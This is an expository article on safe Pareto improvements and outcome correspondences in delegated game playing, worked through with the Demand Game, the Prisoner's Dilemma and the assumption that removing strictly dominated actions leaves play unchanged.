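# Outcome correspondence assumptions in the theory of safe Pareto improvements

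## Delegated games and safe Pareto improvements

In game theory, a Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off, and it is strict if at least one player gains. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to a game that is certain to be a Pareto improvement, even though no one can predict how the players would act in either the original game or the changed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* for cases in which people delegate a strategic decision to agents.

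Anyone who can choose which game other people will play faces a similar problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, imagine a friend of Alice and Bob who must decide whether the two will play Chicken, a game of brinkmanship with several plausible results, or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. The better choice depends on how Alice and Bob would play Chicken, which the friend does not know. One can sometimes compare two games without predicting how either will be played. Such a comparison rests on assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in the other, known as outcome correspondences.

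### The Demand Game

The standard example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and a desert between them in which geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to claim the desert and whether to raise an army, which gives it four possible actions:

- DM, "demand with military": invade and annex the desert.
- RM, "refrain with military": leave the desert to the other country, but build defences at home.
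- DL, "demand with leader": send only the country's leader to claim the desert.
- RL: neither claim the desert nor raise an army.

Game theorists write such a situation as a normal-form game, which consists of a set of actions for each player and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. An outcome is one action for each player, taken together, so this game has sixteen. In the payoffs that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, the first number in each cell belongs to Aliceland and the second to Bobbesia:

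| | Bobbesia plays DM | Bobbesia plays RM | Bobbesia plays DL | Bobbesia plays RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland plays DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland plays RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland plays DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland plays RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send armies to take the desert, they fight a devastating war and each gets −3. If only one country has an army, it can invade the other, in which case the invader gets 5 and the other country gets −5. If neither has an army, both leaders can demand the desert without causing harm, and each gets 1.

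An action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Formally, aᵢ strictly dominates bᵢ if uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every a₋ᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's payoff and a₋ᵢ is the other players' actions. For both countries, DM and RM, the two actions with an army, each strictly dominate both DL and RL. For example, against Bobbesia's four actions in turn, DM gives Aliceland −3, 2, 5 and 5, while DL gives it −5, −5, 1 and 2.

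Removing a strictly dominated action can make other actions dominated, because an action may be good only against the one removed. The reduced game is what remains after strictly dominated actions are removed repeatedly until none are left. The order of removal does not affect the result. In the Demand Game, one round of removal is enough, and the reduced game is the top left corner of the table, where each country chooses between DM and RM.

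That corner is a version of Chicken. Each country wants to demand if the other refrains and to refrain if the other demands. The game has three Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Two are (DM, RM) and (RM, DM). In the third, each country plays DM with probability 1/4 and RM with probability 3/4, so war breaks out with probability 1/16.

### Players and their representatives

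Each parliament appoints a commission, led by Alice for Aliceland and by Bob for Bobbesia, to choose its action. The parliaments are the original players, whose interests are at stake, and the commissions are their representatives. A parliament could order its commission to play DM, but it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own, so it would naturally tell the commission to make whatever demands are best for the country. The default is the result when the representatives play the original game under this instruction.

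Economists have a large literature on principals and agents, most of it about agents who have interests of their own. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that a representative has no conflicting incentives and just knows better than its principal how to play.

Without dictating an action, the original players can influence the representatives in two ways. They can limit the actions a representative may choose from, and they can assign it payoffs that differ from their own, for instance through a contract that pays Alice according to a different table. Together, these instructions define a new game G', which the representatives play instead of the original game G. The original players still judge the outcome of G' by their original payoffs, not the ones they assigned to the representatives.

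Instructions are public and binding, so each representative can see what the other has to do. The representatives play in the ordinary way and cannot make further commitments or delegate again. They could be human negotiators on contract or software agents whose goals come from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, regard the setting as demanding, since the other side must see clearly into a representative's decision-making before it can believe that the representative really pursues the altered payoffs. They doubt that this is possible when the people with a stake in the result make the decision in their own minds.

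Let Π be the rule that gives the outcome the representatives would reach in any game. Π(G) is then the outcome of the original game, and Π(G') is the outcome the same representatives would reach under the new instructions. The original players do not know Π, but in some games this hardly matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so Π(G) is (Defect, Defect). Both players prefer mutual cooperation (3 each) to mutual defection (2 each), so an agreement that makes both representatives cooperate is certain to improve on Π(G). Strict dominance does not determine Π(G) in the Demand Game, because it leaves each side with two very different actions.

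### Why the original players do not estimate expected payoffs

The parliaments could improve on the default by working out the expected payoff of leaving everything to the commissions, then ordering a mixture of outcomes that gives both countries more. For example, if both parliaments were sure that the commissions would play the third equilibrium, in which demands are randomised, each country would expect 3/4. Both would then prefer (RM, RM), which gives 1 to each.

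That expectation is hard to justify because there is no widely accepted procedure for picking one equilibrium out of several. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". The Demand Game treats both countries alike, which might make its only symmetric equilibrium the natural forecast, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game for simplicity and that many games offer no comparable hint. The parliaments also delegated precisely because they could not or would not evaluate the game properly. They face Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the possible results.

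Even parliaments with firm forecasts may fail to reach an agreement, because their forecasts can conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe players of Chicken who each expect their own favorite equilibrium, so that no available agreement looks like a gain to both. The same can happen in the Demand Game, where the two payoffs never add up to more than 2. If each parliament expects its own commission to win the desert and collect 2, no mixture of outcomes can match both expectations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the parties have reason to misreport their beliefs. A parliament that privately fears a war may still say it expects victory, because this strengthens its claim to compensation. The parties might then never find a deal that honest forecasts would allow.

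### The definition

An SPI avoids the need for forecasts by requiring that the change do no harm under any of them. Let u stand for the payoffs of the original players. A new game G' is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G')) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for each original player separately. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, some player i has uᵢ(Π(G')) > uᵢ(Π(G)) with positive probability.

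Both sides of the inequality use the same u, so the representatives' payoffs in G' affect the comparison only through the choices they lead to. The inequality makes sense only if a player's payoffs are comparable across games, as if one scale covered the outcomes of every game the representatives might play.

"With certainty" needs interpreting because the original players attach no probabilities to Π. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, reads it as "for every Π that meets the assumptions". Oesterheld and Conitzer explain it similarly, by analogy with dominance in decision theory. Each candidate for Π is a model of how the representatives work, and an original player should prefer G' if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one.

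On this reading, G and G' are compared under each admissible Π separately, with the same Π applied to both games. This is much weaker than requiring the worst outcome of G' to beat the best outcome of G. Aliceland might get 2 in some outcome of G and 0 in some outcome of G', and G' could still be safe, as long as no admissible Π produces the first outcome in G and the second in G'. Whether G' is safe therefore depends on which pairs of outcomes the assumptions about Π rule out.

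Definitions of "safe Pareto improvement" vary somewhat. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld reserve the term for changes from which someone could strictly gain under some Π that fits the assumptions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) define it more broadly, as any transformation of the players' strategies that guarantees a Pareto improvement, whether or not it works by giving representatives a new game.

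### A safe improvement on the Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army, which leaves only DL and RL, and that they assign the commissions these payoffs:

| Alice ↓ / Bob → | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Three of the four cells repeat the true payoffs. The exception is (DL, DL), where both leaders claim the desert. The parliaments value that outcome at 1 each, but they instruct the commissions to treat it as if it were as bad as war.

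The new table has the same numbers as the reduced Demand Game, with DL in the place of DM and RL in the place of RM. Two games related like this are isomorphic. The general definition allows somewhat more: an isomorphism is a one-to-one renaming φ of each player's actions such that, for some positive scale factor λᵢ and constant cᵢ for each player,

uᵢ(a) = λᵢ u'ᵢ(φ(a)) + cᵢ

for every outcome a, where u' gives the payoffs in the second game. Here every λᵢ is 1 and every cᵢ is 0. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper, by contrast, two versions of Chicken are isomorphic although every payoff in one is twice its counterpart in the other plus 4.

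The argument that the new game is safe relies on two assumptions about how the commissions will play. The first is that in the original game they will not play DL or RL, which are strictly dominated, and will choose between DM and RM just as they would if the other two actions did not exist. The second is that they will play the reduced game and the new game in matching ways because the two are isomorphic, so they would reach (RL, DL) in the new game exactly when they would have reached (RM, DM) in the original one. The last step is to compare the four pairs of outcomes, with every payoff on the original players' scale.

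| Outcome of the original game | Payoffs | Matching outcome of the new game | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | −3, −3 | (DL, DL) | 1, 1 |
| (DM, RM) | 2, 0 | (DL, RL) | 2, 0 |
| (RM, DM) | 0, 2 | (RL, DL) | 0, 2 |
| (RM, RM) | 1, 1 | (RL, RL) | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain 4 in the first. The improvement is strict if there was some chance of war under the default. We cannot tell from the argument how large that chance is or which country would have backed down. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld build both assumptions into their definition of one kind of SPI. An SPI of this kind is a new game whose reduced form is isomorphic to that of the original, with no payoff lower than its counterpart and at least one higher.

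The parliaments misstate their own preferences to the commissions because a plain ban on armies would prevent war but could leave a country worse off. By the true payoffs, DL gives Aliceland 1 against DL and 2 against RL, while RL gives it 0 and 1, so DL strictly dominates RL. Under a plain ban, both commissions would therefore send their leaders, and each country would get 1. That is better than war, but worse than the 2 a country would have got if its rival had backed down. The artificial −3 preserves the old dilemma, so a commission that would have yielded to an army still has a reason to yield to a leader.

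Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's giving the matching one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can form a Nash equilibrium between the original players if the default gives every player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In this equilibrium, each player submits a program that plays the new game if the other programs are identical to it and punishes any player who submits something else.

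In some games, changing one side's instructions is enough for a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and must each pick one of two projects. The first robot gains by stealing from the resource whatever the second does, so the second guards it, which leaves both worse off. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, guarding becomes pointless. But the robots must still choose projects, and the payoffs no longer correspond to the old ones, so the second owner might fear that the change will lead to project choices that are worse for him. The first owner therefore also gives her robot altered payoffs, which make the new choice of project isomorphic to the old one.

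Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the two assumptions fairly weak, but the guarantee needs both. Suppose one commission would have raised an army in the original game while the other left its country unarmed. The armed country would have got 5, but no outcome of the new game gives anyone more than 2. Or suppose the commissions do avoid dominated actions, but Bob takes a clash of leaders less seriously than his instructions require and demands more often than he would have with an army. The new game might then end in (DL, DL) when the old one would have ended in (DM, RM), and Aliceland would get 1 instead of 2.

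## What an outcome correspondence states and why safety depends on one

The safety argument for the new Demand Game relied on claims that match the outcomes of one game with those of another. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) formalize these claims as a relation between games, which makes it possible to state the assumptions behind such arguments exactly and to derive new claims from old ones.

Let A be the set of outcomes of a game G, and A' the set of outcomes of another game G'. Let Φ be a function that assigns to each outcome a in A a set Φ(a) of outcomes in A'. Then G corresponds to G' under Φ, in symbols G ∼Φ G', if

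Π(G') ∈ Φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

The outcome that the representatives would reach in G' is certain to be in the set that Φ assigns to the outcome they would reach in G.

### Functions whose values are sets

The set Φ(a) can have one member, several or none. If it has one, knowing that G would result in a is enough to know what would happen in G'. If it has several, knowing this only narrows the possibilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example that if G would result in a, then G' would result in either a' or a''.

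At one extreme, Φ(a) is the whole of A' for every a. Because A' contains every outcome the representatives could reach in G', this correspondence holds between any two games and so carries no information.

At the other extreme, Φ(a) is the empty set. This expresses the belief that the representatives never reach a in G. If they did, their outcome in G' would have to belong to a set with no members, but G' must have some outcome. Assigning the empty set to every outcome that contains a certain action expresses the belief that a representative never plays that action. Similarly, if an outcome a' belongs to none of the sets Φ(a), the representatives never reach a' in G'.

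Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) define a set-valued function Φ as a set of pairs (a, a'), which can be drawn as a grid. Its rows are the outcomes of G, its columns are the outcomes of G', and the cell for (a, a') has a tick whenever a' is in Φ(a). The correspondence is the claim that the pair the representatives would produce, (Π(G), Π(G')), has a tick. The claim is stronger when there are fewer ticks. A row without ticks implies that its outcome never occurs in G, and a column without ticks implies the same for G'. A grid with a tick in every cell is the uninformative correspondence.

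### A claim about particular representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that G ∼Φ G' is a statement about Π, so it may be true of some representatives and false of others, and the payoff tables alone cannot show which. Suppose that in the original Demand Game Alice's commission would demand the desert and Bob's would refrain, but that in the new game, without armies, Alice's would refrain and Bob's would demand. The outcomes are (DM, RM) in the original game and (RL, DL) in the new one. Each is a Nash equilibrium of its game, so someone who studied either game alone would find no fault with the commissions. But the correspondence that matches DM with DL and RM with RL does not hold for these commissions, and the change would lower Aliceland's payoff by 2.

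A correspondence concerns the outcomes of the two games jointly, so accurate forecasts for each game would not be enough either. Suppose everyone agrees that in both games one side would demand and the other would refrain, with each side equally likely to win. This leaves open whether the country that would win the desert in the original game would also win it in the new game. Claims that only relate the probabilities in one game to those in the other are therefore weaker than a correspondence.

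Observation cannot settle the question directly either, because the parliaments give one set of instructions and the commissions play one game, so at most one of Π(G) and Π(G') is ever realized. If the commissions play the new game and reach (DL, RL), nobody can check that they would have reached (DM, RM) in the old one. The original players have to justify a correspondence using what they know about how their representatives make decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer accordingly describe the relation as expressing the original players' beliefs about similarities in play across games.

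### Rules for deriving new correspondences

Some outcome correspondences follow from others, whatever the representatives are like. The 2022 paper proves a short list of rules for deriving them, and each proof takes a line or two.

Every game corresponds to itself under the identity function, which takes each outcome a to {a}. This follows from Π(G) = Π(G), which assumes that Π(G) is the same outcome wherever G appears in an argument, even if the representatives choose at random.

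**Inversion.** If G ∼Φ G', then G' ∼Φ⁻¹ G, where Φ⁻¹(a') is the set of all outcomes a such that a' is in Φ(a). Inversion swaps the grid's rows and columns but keeps the tick for the pair that the representatives would produce, so a true correspondence stays true. However, if Φ links each outcome only to better ones, Φ⁻¹ links each outcome only to worse ones.

**Chaining.** If G ∼Φ G' and G' ∼Ψ G'', then G ∼Ψ∘Φ G''. Here Ψ∘Φ applies Φ first and then Ψ, so (Ψ∘Φ)(a) is the union of the sets Ψ(a') over all a' in Φ(a). The result follows because Π(G') is in Φ(Π(G)) and Π(G'') is in Ψ(Π(G')), so Π(G'') is in (Ψ∘Φ)(Π(G)).

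Chaining combines small steps into a long argument, but it can lose information. For example, if the middle game has only one outcome, the chain assigns the same set to every outcome of G that it does not exclude, so any finer connection between the first and last games is lost.

**Coarsening.** If G ∼Φ G' and every Φ(a) is contained in Ξ(a), then G ∼Ξ G', because a set that is certain to contain the outcome still contains it when members are added. Someone who doubts an exact match between two games may therefore still accept a looser correspondence, the loosest being the uninformative one.

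**Intersection.** If G ∼Φ G' and G ∼Ξ G', then G ∼Φ∩Ξ G', where (Φ∩Ξ)(a) contains the outcomes in both Φ(a) and Ξ(a). This holds because if the outcome of G' is certain to be in each of two sets, it is certain to be in their overlap. This rule is not in the 2022 list. Oesterheld and Conitzer added it in 2025 and noted that it makes inference stronger.

The Demand Game shows what intersection adds. Suppose the parliaments know that Alice's commission would demand in the new game exactly when it would demand in the reduced game, whose actions are DM and RM, and that the same is true of Bob's commission. The fact about Alice's commission alone links (DM, RM) to both (DL, DL) and (DL, RL), since it leaves Bob's choice open. Aliceland's payoff might then fall from 2 to 1, because (DL, DL) gives each side 1. The fact about Bob's commission alone links (DM, RM) to (DL, RL) and (RL, RL), and Aliceland's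 payoff might again fall to 1. Only (DL, RL) is in both sets, and it has the same payoffs as (DM, RM). Inversion, chaining and coarsening cannot combine the two facts in this way, because chaining one with the other only produces looser correspondences.

Identity, inversion and chaining resemble the three properties of an equivalence relation: reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity. But ∼ is not an ordinary relation between two games, because it also involves Φ. We get an ordinary equivalence relation if we call two games equivalent when some one-to-one matching of their outcomes is a true correspondence.

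### The two steps of the Demand Game

We can use these rules to write the previous section's argument as a short derivation. Let G be the Demand Game, H its reduced game and G' the new game with the actions DL and RL.

The first step is G ∼Φ H, where Φ(a) = {a} for the four outcomes in which both countries have armies and Φ(a) = ∅ for the other twelve. This correspondence comes from removing one strictly dominated action at a time, two for each country, and chaining the four resulting correspondences.

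The second step is H ∼Ψ G', where Ψ is the isomorphism between the two games that replaces DM with DL and RM with RL for both countries. For example, Ψ(RM, DM) = {(RL, DL)}.

Chaining the steps gives G ∼Ψ∘Φ G'. The combined function produces the four pairs compared earlier. It maps every other outcome of G to the empty set because Φ already does.

Neither step makes an original player worse off. Φ leaves each remaining outcome unchanged, and Ψ changes the payoffs only where it replaces war with a harmless clash of leaders.

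### The theorem that links correspondence to safety

A correspondence Φ from G to G' is Pareto-improving if

u(a') ≥ u(a) for every a in A and every a' in Φ(a),

where u gives the payoffs of the original players and the inequality has to hold for each of them. An outcome to which Φ assigns the empty set passes automatically, since there is nothing to compare it with. Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 paper connects this property with safety:

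G' is a safe Pareto improvement on G if and only if G ∼Φ G' for some Pareto-improving Φ.

For the "if" half, suppose such a Φ exists. By the definition of correspondence, Π(G') is certain to be in Φ(Π(G)). Since Φ is Pareto-improving, every outcome in that set is at least as good as Π(G) for every original player. So u(Π(G')) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty, which is the definition of an SPI.

For the "only if" half, suppose that G' is an SPI on G. Define a function Φ* that links each outcome of G to everything in G' that is at least as good for all the original players:

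Φ*(a) = {a' in A' : u(a') ≥ u(a)}.

Φ* is Pareto-improving by construction. Because G' is an SPI, u(Π(G')) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty, so Π(G') is certain to be in Φ*(Π(G)). Hence G ∼Φ* G', which completes the proof. (The published version opens this half with the inequality the wrong way round, an evident misprint that does no damage to the argument.)

The "only if" half is close to a restatement of the definition. One can work out Φ* from the payoffs without knowing anything about the representatives. The claim G ∼Φ* G' means that Π(G') is among the outcomes at least as good for everyone as Π(G), which is the definition of a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) acknowledge that the condition for a safe improvement is itself an outcome correspondence claim. The theorem does not identify any further similarity between G and G' that all safe improvements must share.

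By the theorem, anyone who claims that a change is safe is claiming that a Pareto-improving correspondence holds, and has to give reasons for believing it. The theorem doesn't provide those reasons, so they have to come from assumptions about the representatives, except in a few cases that Oesterheld and Conitzer call trivial. For example, if one outcome of G is better for everyone than every other outcome, the original players can order their representatives to play it. The uninformative correspondence is then enough, because the new game has only that one outcome.

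In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, the players instead build the correspondence into their programs. The new programs start from the actions that the default programs would have returned and, where these are inefficient, replace them with something better for everyone. Because the programs themselves implement the link between old and new outcomes, nobody has to assume that two separate games would go in matching ways.

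In their November 2026 paper, by contrast, Sauerberg and Oesterheld build the two standard assumptions into the definition of an SPI, and note that earlier work had to prove as results what they state as definitions. Their approach is simpler when one takes the assumptions for granted. The earlier approach is more useful for examining the assumptions, because one can replace an assumption without changing the meaning of "safe".

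Pareto-improving correspondences chain together, so if G' is safe relative to G and G'' is safe relative to G', then G'' is safe relative to G. The proof of the theorem doesn't require Π(G) and Π(G') to come from games. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that a similar result holds for any two uncertain quantities whose values the original players can compare, so the theorem covers other kinds of instructions too. They expect informative correspondences between ordinary play and these other instructions to be hard to find. There is an easy exception when several SPIs are available. The original players can have their representatives choose among them by a shared random draw, since each possible result of the draw is safe.

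### A test for correspondences

Φ* depends only on payoffs, so it can be used to test any proposed correspondence. Suppose one knows only that G ∼Φ G' and which outcomes can occur in each game. This is enough to prove G' safe exactly when, for every outcome a that can occur in G, every outcome in Φ(a) that can occur in G' is also in Φ*(a).

If Φ stays inside Φ* in this way, the outcome the representatives would reach in G' is at least as good for everyone as the one they would reach in G, whichever that is. Now suppose that for some possible a, Φ(a) contains a possible outcome a' outside Φ*(a). Then we cannot rule out that the representatives would reach a in G and a' in G', in which case some original player would be worse off.

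For the Demand Game and its replacement, Φ* is as follows. All payoffs are those of the original players.

| Outcome of the original game | Payoffs | Outcomes of the new game in Φ* |
|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | −3, −3 | all four |
| (DM, RM) or (DL, RL) | 2, 0 | (DL, RL) |
| (RM, DM) or (RL, DL) | 0, 2 | (RL, DL) |
| (RM, RM), (DL, DL) or (RL, RL) | 1, 1 | (DL, DL) and (RL, RL) |
| One country has an army and the other does not (eight outcomes) | 5, −5 or −5, 5 | none |

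The table shows how much room for error the safety argument has. If the commissions would have gone to war, how they play the new game does not matter, because each of its outcomes is better for both countries. If both would have refrained, they can both claim the desert or both refrain in the new game. The match has to be exact only where one country would have backed down. If Bobbesia would have yielded the desert, it has to yield it again, or Aliceland is worse off. The isomorphism matches every outcome, which is more than safety requires.

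The last row leaves no options, so the argument works only if these eight outcomes never occur. The assumption about dominated actions excludes them. It also excludes the four outcomes in which neither country has an army, although those four would be harmless if the commissions made the same choices in the new game.

A new game can be unsafe even when we can predict how it will be played. Under a plain ban on armies, both commissions would send their leaders, so the correspondence links all four outcomes of the reduced game to (DL, DL). It fails the test at (DM, RM), where Φ* contains only (DL, RL), and at (RM, DM).

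A correspondence that fails the test does not show that the new game is unsafe. For example, the uninformative correspondence holds between the Demand Game and its replacement, and it fails the test. But if the commissions satisfy both standard assumptions, a stronger correspondence also holds between the two games, and it passes. Showing that G' is unsafe requires a Π that fits all the assumptions and produces a pair of outcomes outside Φ*.

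The test also works for goals other than a Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 version allows any preferences over outcomes, including those of a single player or of an outsider who chooses the game. Φ*(a) is then the set of outcomes at least as good as a by those preferences, and the rest of the test stays the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention changes that are safe for Player 1 alone. Φ* is larger for such changes, so the test is easier to pass. If only Aliceland's payoffs counted, (RM, DM) could lead to any outcome of the new game, because Aliceland gets 0 in (RM, DM) and at least 0 in every outcome of the new game.

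### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In some games the uninformative correspondence does half of the work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let G' be a game in which each representative has only one action, Cooperate. Since the representatives have nothing to choose, their assigned payoffs make no difference. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that G' is a strict SPI on the Prisoner's Dilemma, using only the assumption about dominated actions.

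Defecting strictly dominates cooperating for both players. Removing Cooperate for each player and chaining the two resulting correspondences gives G ∼Φ H, where H has the single outcome (Defect, Defect). Φ maps that outcome to itself and the other three to the empty set. The uninformative correspondence, which allows any outcome of G', then links H to G'. It is normally useless, but here G' has only one outcome, (Cooperate, Cooperate). Chaining it with Φ therefore maps (Defect, Defect) to (Cooperate, Cooperate) and the other three outcomes of G to the empty set. Each player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

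The proof needs the dominance step. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector would get 4, which is more than any outcome of G' would give that player. Φ* is therefore empty for those two outcomes, so an argument for safety has to exclude them, though it does not have to exclude (Cooperate, Cooperate), which Φ* would map to itself. The proof does not use isomorphism, because it does not depend on how the representatives would play another game with a similar structure.

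The same method works when only one player changes her instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Temptation Game is the earlier two-robot example without the choice of projects. Player 1's robot steals (T) or refrains (R), and Player 2's robot controls access to the resource (C) or leaves it free (F). Dominance reduces the game to (T, C), with payoffs of 1 and 2. Player 1 can instead order her robot to refrain. F then strictly dominates C, and the new game reduces to (R, F), where each player's payoff is 4.

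The formal proof starts with a correspondence from the original game to (T, C), followed by the uninformative one from (T, C) to (R, F). The dominance assumption gives a correspondence from the new game to (R, F), and inverting it completes the chain from the original game to the new one. The complete chain links (T, C) only to (R, F). Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a much simpler theory, in which Player 1 moves first and Player 2 responds, could justify this change.

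Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an SPI "simple" if every outcome left in the reduced new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome left in the reduced original. One can prove a simple SPI without knowing which new outcome corresponds to which original outcome, and without assuming anything about isomorphic games. The Demand Game has no simple SPI. Its reduced game contains one outcome that gives Aliceland 2 and another that gives Bobbesia 2, so a simple SPI would have to give both countries at least 2, but their payoffs never add up to more than 2. An SPI on the Demand Game therefore has to match new outcomes to original ones according to which country would have won the desert.

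### When the improvement is strict

The theorem also covers changes that make no difference, since the identity rule makes every game a safe Pareto improvement on itself. An SPI is strict only if some original player gains with positive probability. A correspondence alone cannot normally establish this, because it rules out some pairs of outcomes without showing which of the remaining pairs can occur.

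This is why Oesterheld and Conitzer say the improvement in the Demand Game is strict only if there is some chance of war. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs no such condition, because dominance leaves only one possible outcome and both players gain from the change.

One can also express strictness through correspondences, though indirectly. Strictness means that some pair (a, a'), with a' strictly better than a, belongs to every correspondence that holds from G to G'. Any correspondence that holds must include every pair with positive probability, but it would still hold with certainty if one removed a pair with probability zero. Proving safety therefore requires only one suitable correspondence, whereas strictness depends on all the correspondences that hold. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this cumbersome and mostly leave strictness aside.

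Later papers define strictness without probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) require a strict gain under every Π that fits the assumptions. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this requirement, but the Demand Game does not, because both countries get the same payoffs as before if one would have backed down. The Demand Game does meet Sauerberg and Oesterheld's weaker requirement that a strict gain be possible, since neither standard assumption excludes war. But parliaments sure that their commissions would avoid war would still see no benefit in the change.

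## The assumption that removing dominated actions leaves play unchanged

The argument for the new Demand Game begins by discarding the actions without an army. It relies on what Oesterheld and Conitzer call Assumption 1 in their 2022 paper. Suppose player i has an action d in the game G, and another of player i's actions strictly dominates d. Write G − d for the same game without d. Then

G ∼Φ G − d, where Φ(a) = ∅ if a contains d, and Φ(a) = {a} otherwise.

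Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper states the assumption for removing a set of strictly dominated actions in one step. In finite games this is no stronger than the single-action version, because removing the actions one at a time and composing the correspondences gives the same result.

### Avoidance and invariance

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld spell out the assumption as two formulas:

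- Avoidance: Πᵢ(G) ≠ d. The representative does not play the dominated action.
- Invariance: Πᵢ(G) = Πᵢ(G − d). The representative plays the same action whether or not d is available.

Invariance implies avoidance, since nobody can play d in G − d, but avoidance does not imply invariance. Only player i appears in the formulas, but Φ applies to whole outcomes, so the other players' representatives must also act as they would if d did not exist.

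Avoiding dominated actions requires little of a representative, but invariance to their removal also restricts how the representative chooses among the remaining actions. For example, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a representative who satisfies the assumption cannot favor an action based on how many other actions it strictly dominates.

A game from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's November 2026 paper shows what can go wrong with a representative who does give such credit. It is a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has an extra action, Concede:

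| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

For Player 2, Swerve strictly dominates Concede, but Dare does not, because she loses 9 if both players choose Dare. Suppose Player 2's representative picks the action that strictly dominates the most others and breaks ties by choosing the action with the highest possible payoff. She then plays Swerve. If Concede is removed, neither remaining action dominates the other, so she plays Dare, whose highest possible payoff, 5, is larger. Removing a dominated action therefore changes her choice, even though she never plays a dominated action.

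Such a representative can make a supposedly safe change harmful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace the game with a token game, in which the players make announcements and are committed to carrying out the result. Its payoffs are −2 each if both announce Dare, 5 and 3 if only Player 1 does, 3 and 5 if only Player 2 does, and 4 each if neither does. Each outcome is at least as good for both players as its counterpart in Chicken. But the token game has no counterpart to Concede, so this representative would announce Dare. If Player 1's side dares in both games, the payoffs fall from 5 and 1 to −2 each.

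Oesterheld and Conitzer defend the assumption by noting that game theorists have rarely questioned the removal of strictly dominated actions. They also argue that the assumption is implicit in Nash equilibrium, since no equilibrium uses an action that repeated removal eliminates. This is better support for the claim that players avoid dominated actions than for the claim that removing those actions leaves play unchanged. Chicken has the same two pure-action equilibria with and without Concede, and in both of them one side dares and the other swerves. The representative above switches from one equilibrium to the other, which Nash equilibrium allows.

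### Why the order of removal does not matter

In the Temptation Game, where one robot may steal a resource that the other controls, removing dominated actions takes two rounds. For the first robot, stealing strictly dominates refraining, but for the second, controlling access dominates leaving the resource free only once refraining has been removed. Applying avoidance to the original game therefore shows that the first robot steals, but not what the second does. Invariance lets us carry the conclusion that the second robot controls access from the smaller game back to the original.

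Each round of elimination also requires players to know more about each other. *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) explains that a player needs only to be rational to discard her own dominated actions. To discard further actions because her opponents will not play their dominated ones, she must know that they are rational. The next round requires her to know that they know their own opponents are rational, and so on.

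If different orders of removal led to different reduced games, chaining could produce conflicting correspondences for the same original game. This cannot happen with strict dominance in finite games. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this for dominance by randomized strategies. They show that the surviving actions are those a player could justify by beliefs about rational opponents, and this set does not depend on the order of removal.

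Apt (2004), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, gives a more elementary proof using Newman's Lemma. The lemma applies to any step-by-step simplification process that always stops. If, whenever two steps are possible from the same point, further steps can bring their results back together, then every sequence of steps ends at the same place.

Strict dominance meets both conditions. A finite game has only finitely many actions to remove. If G contains two strictly dominated actions, d and e, then e is still strictly dominated after d is removed. If d belongs to another player, e is still worse than the action that dominates it against every remaining combination of the other players' actions. If d dominated e, then whatever dominates d also dominates e. We can therefore remove the two actions in either order and get the same game.

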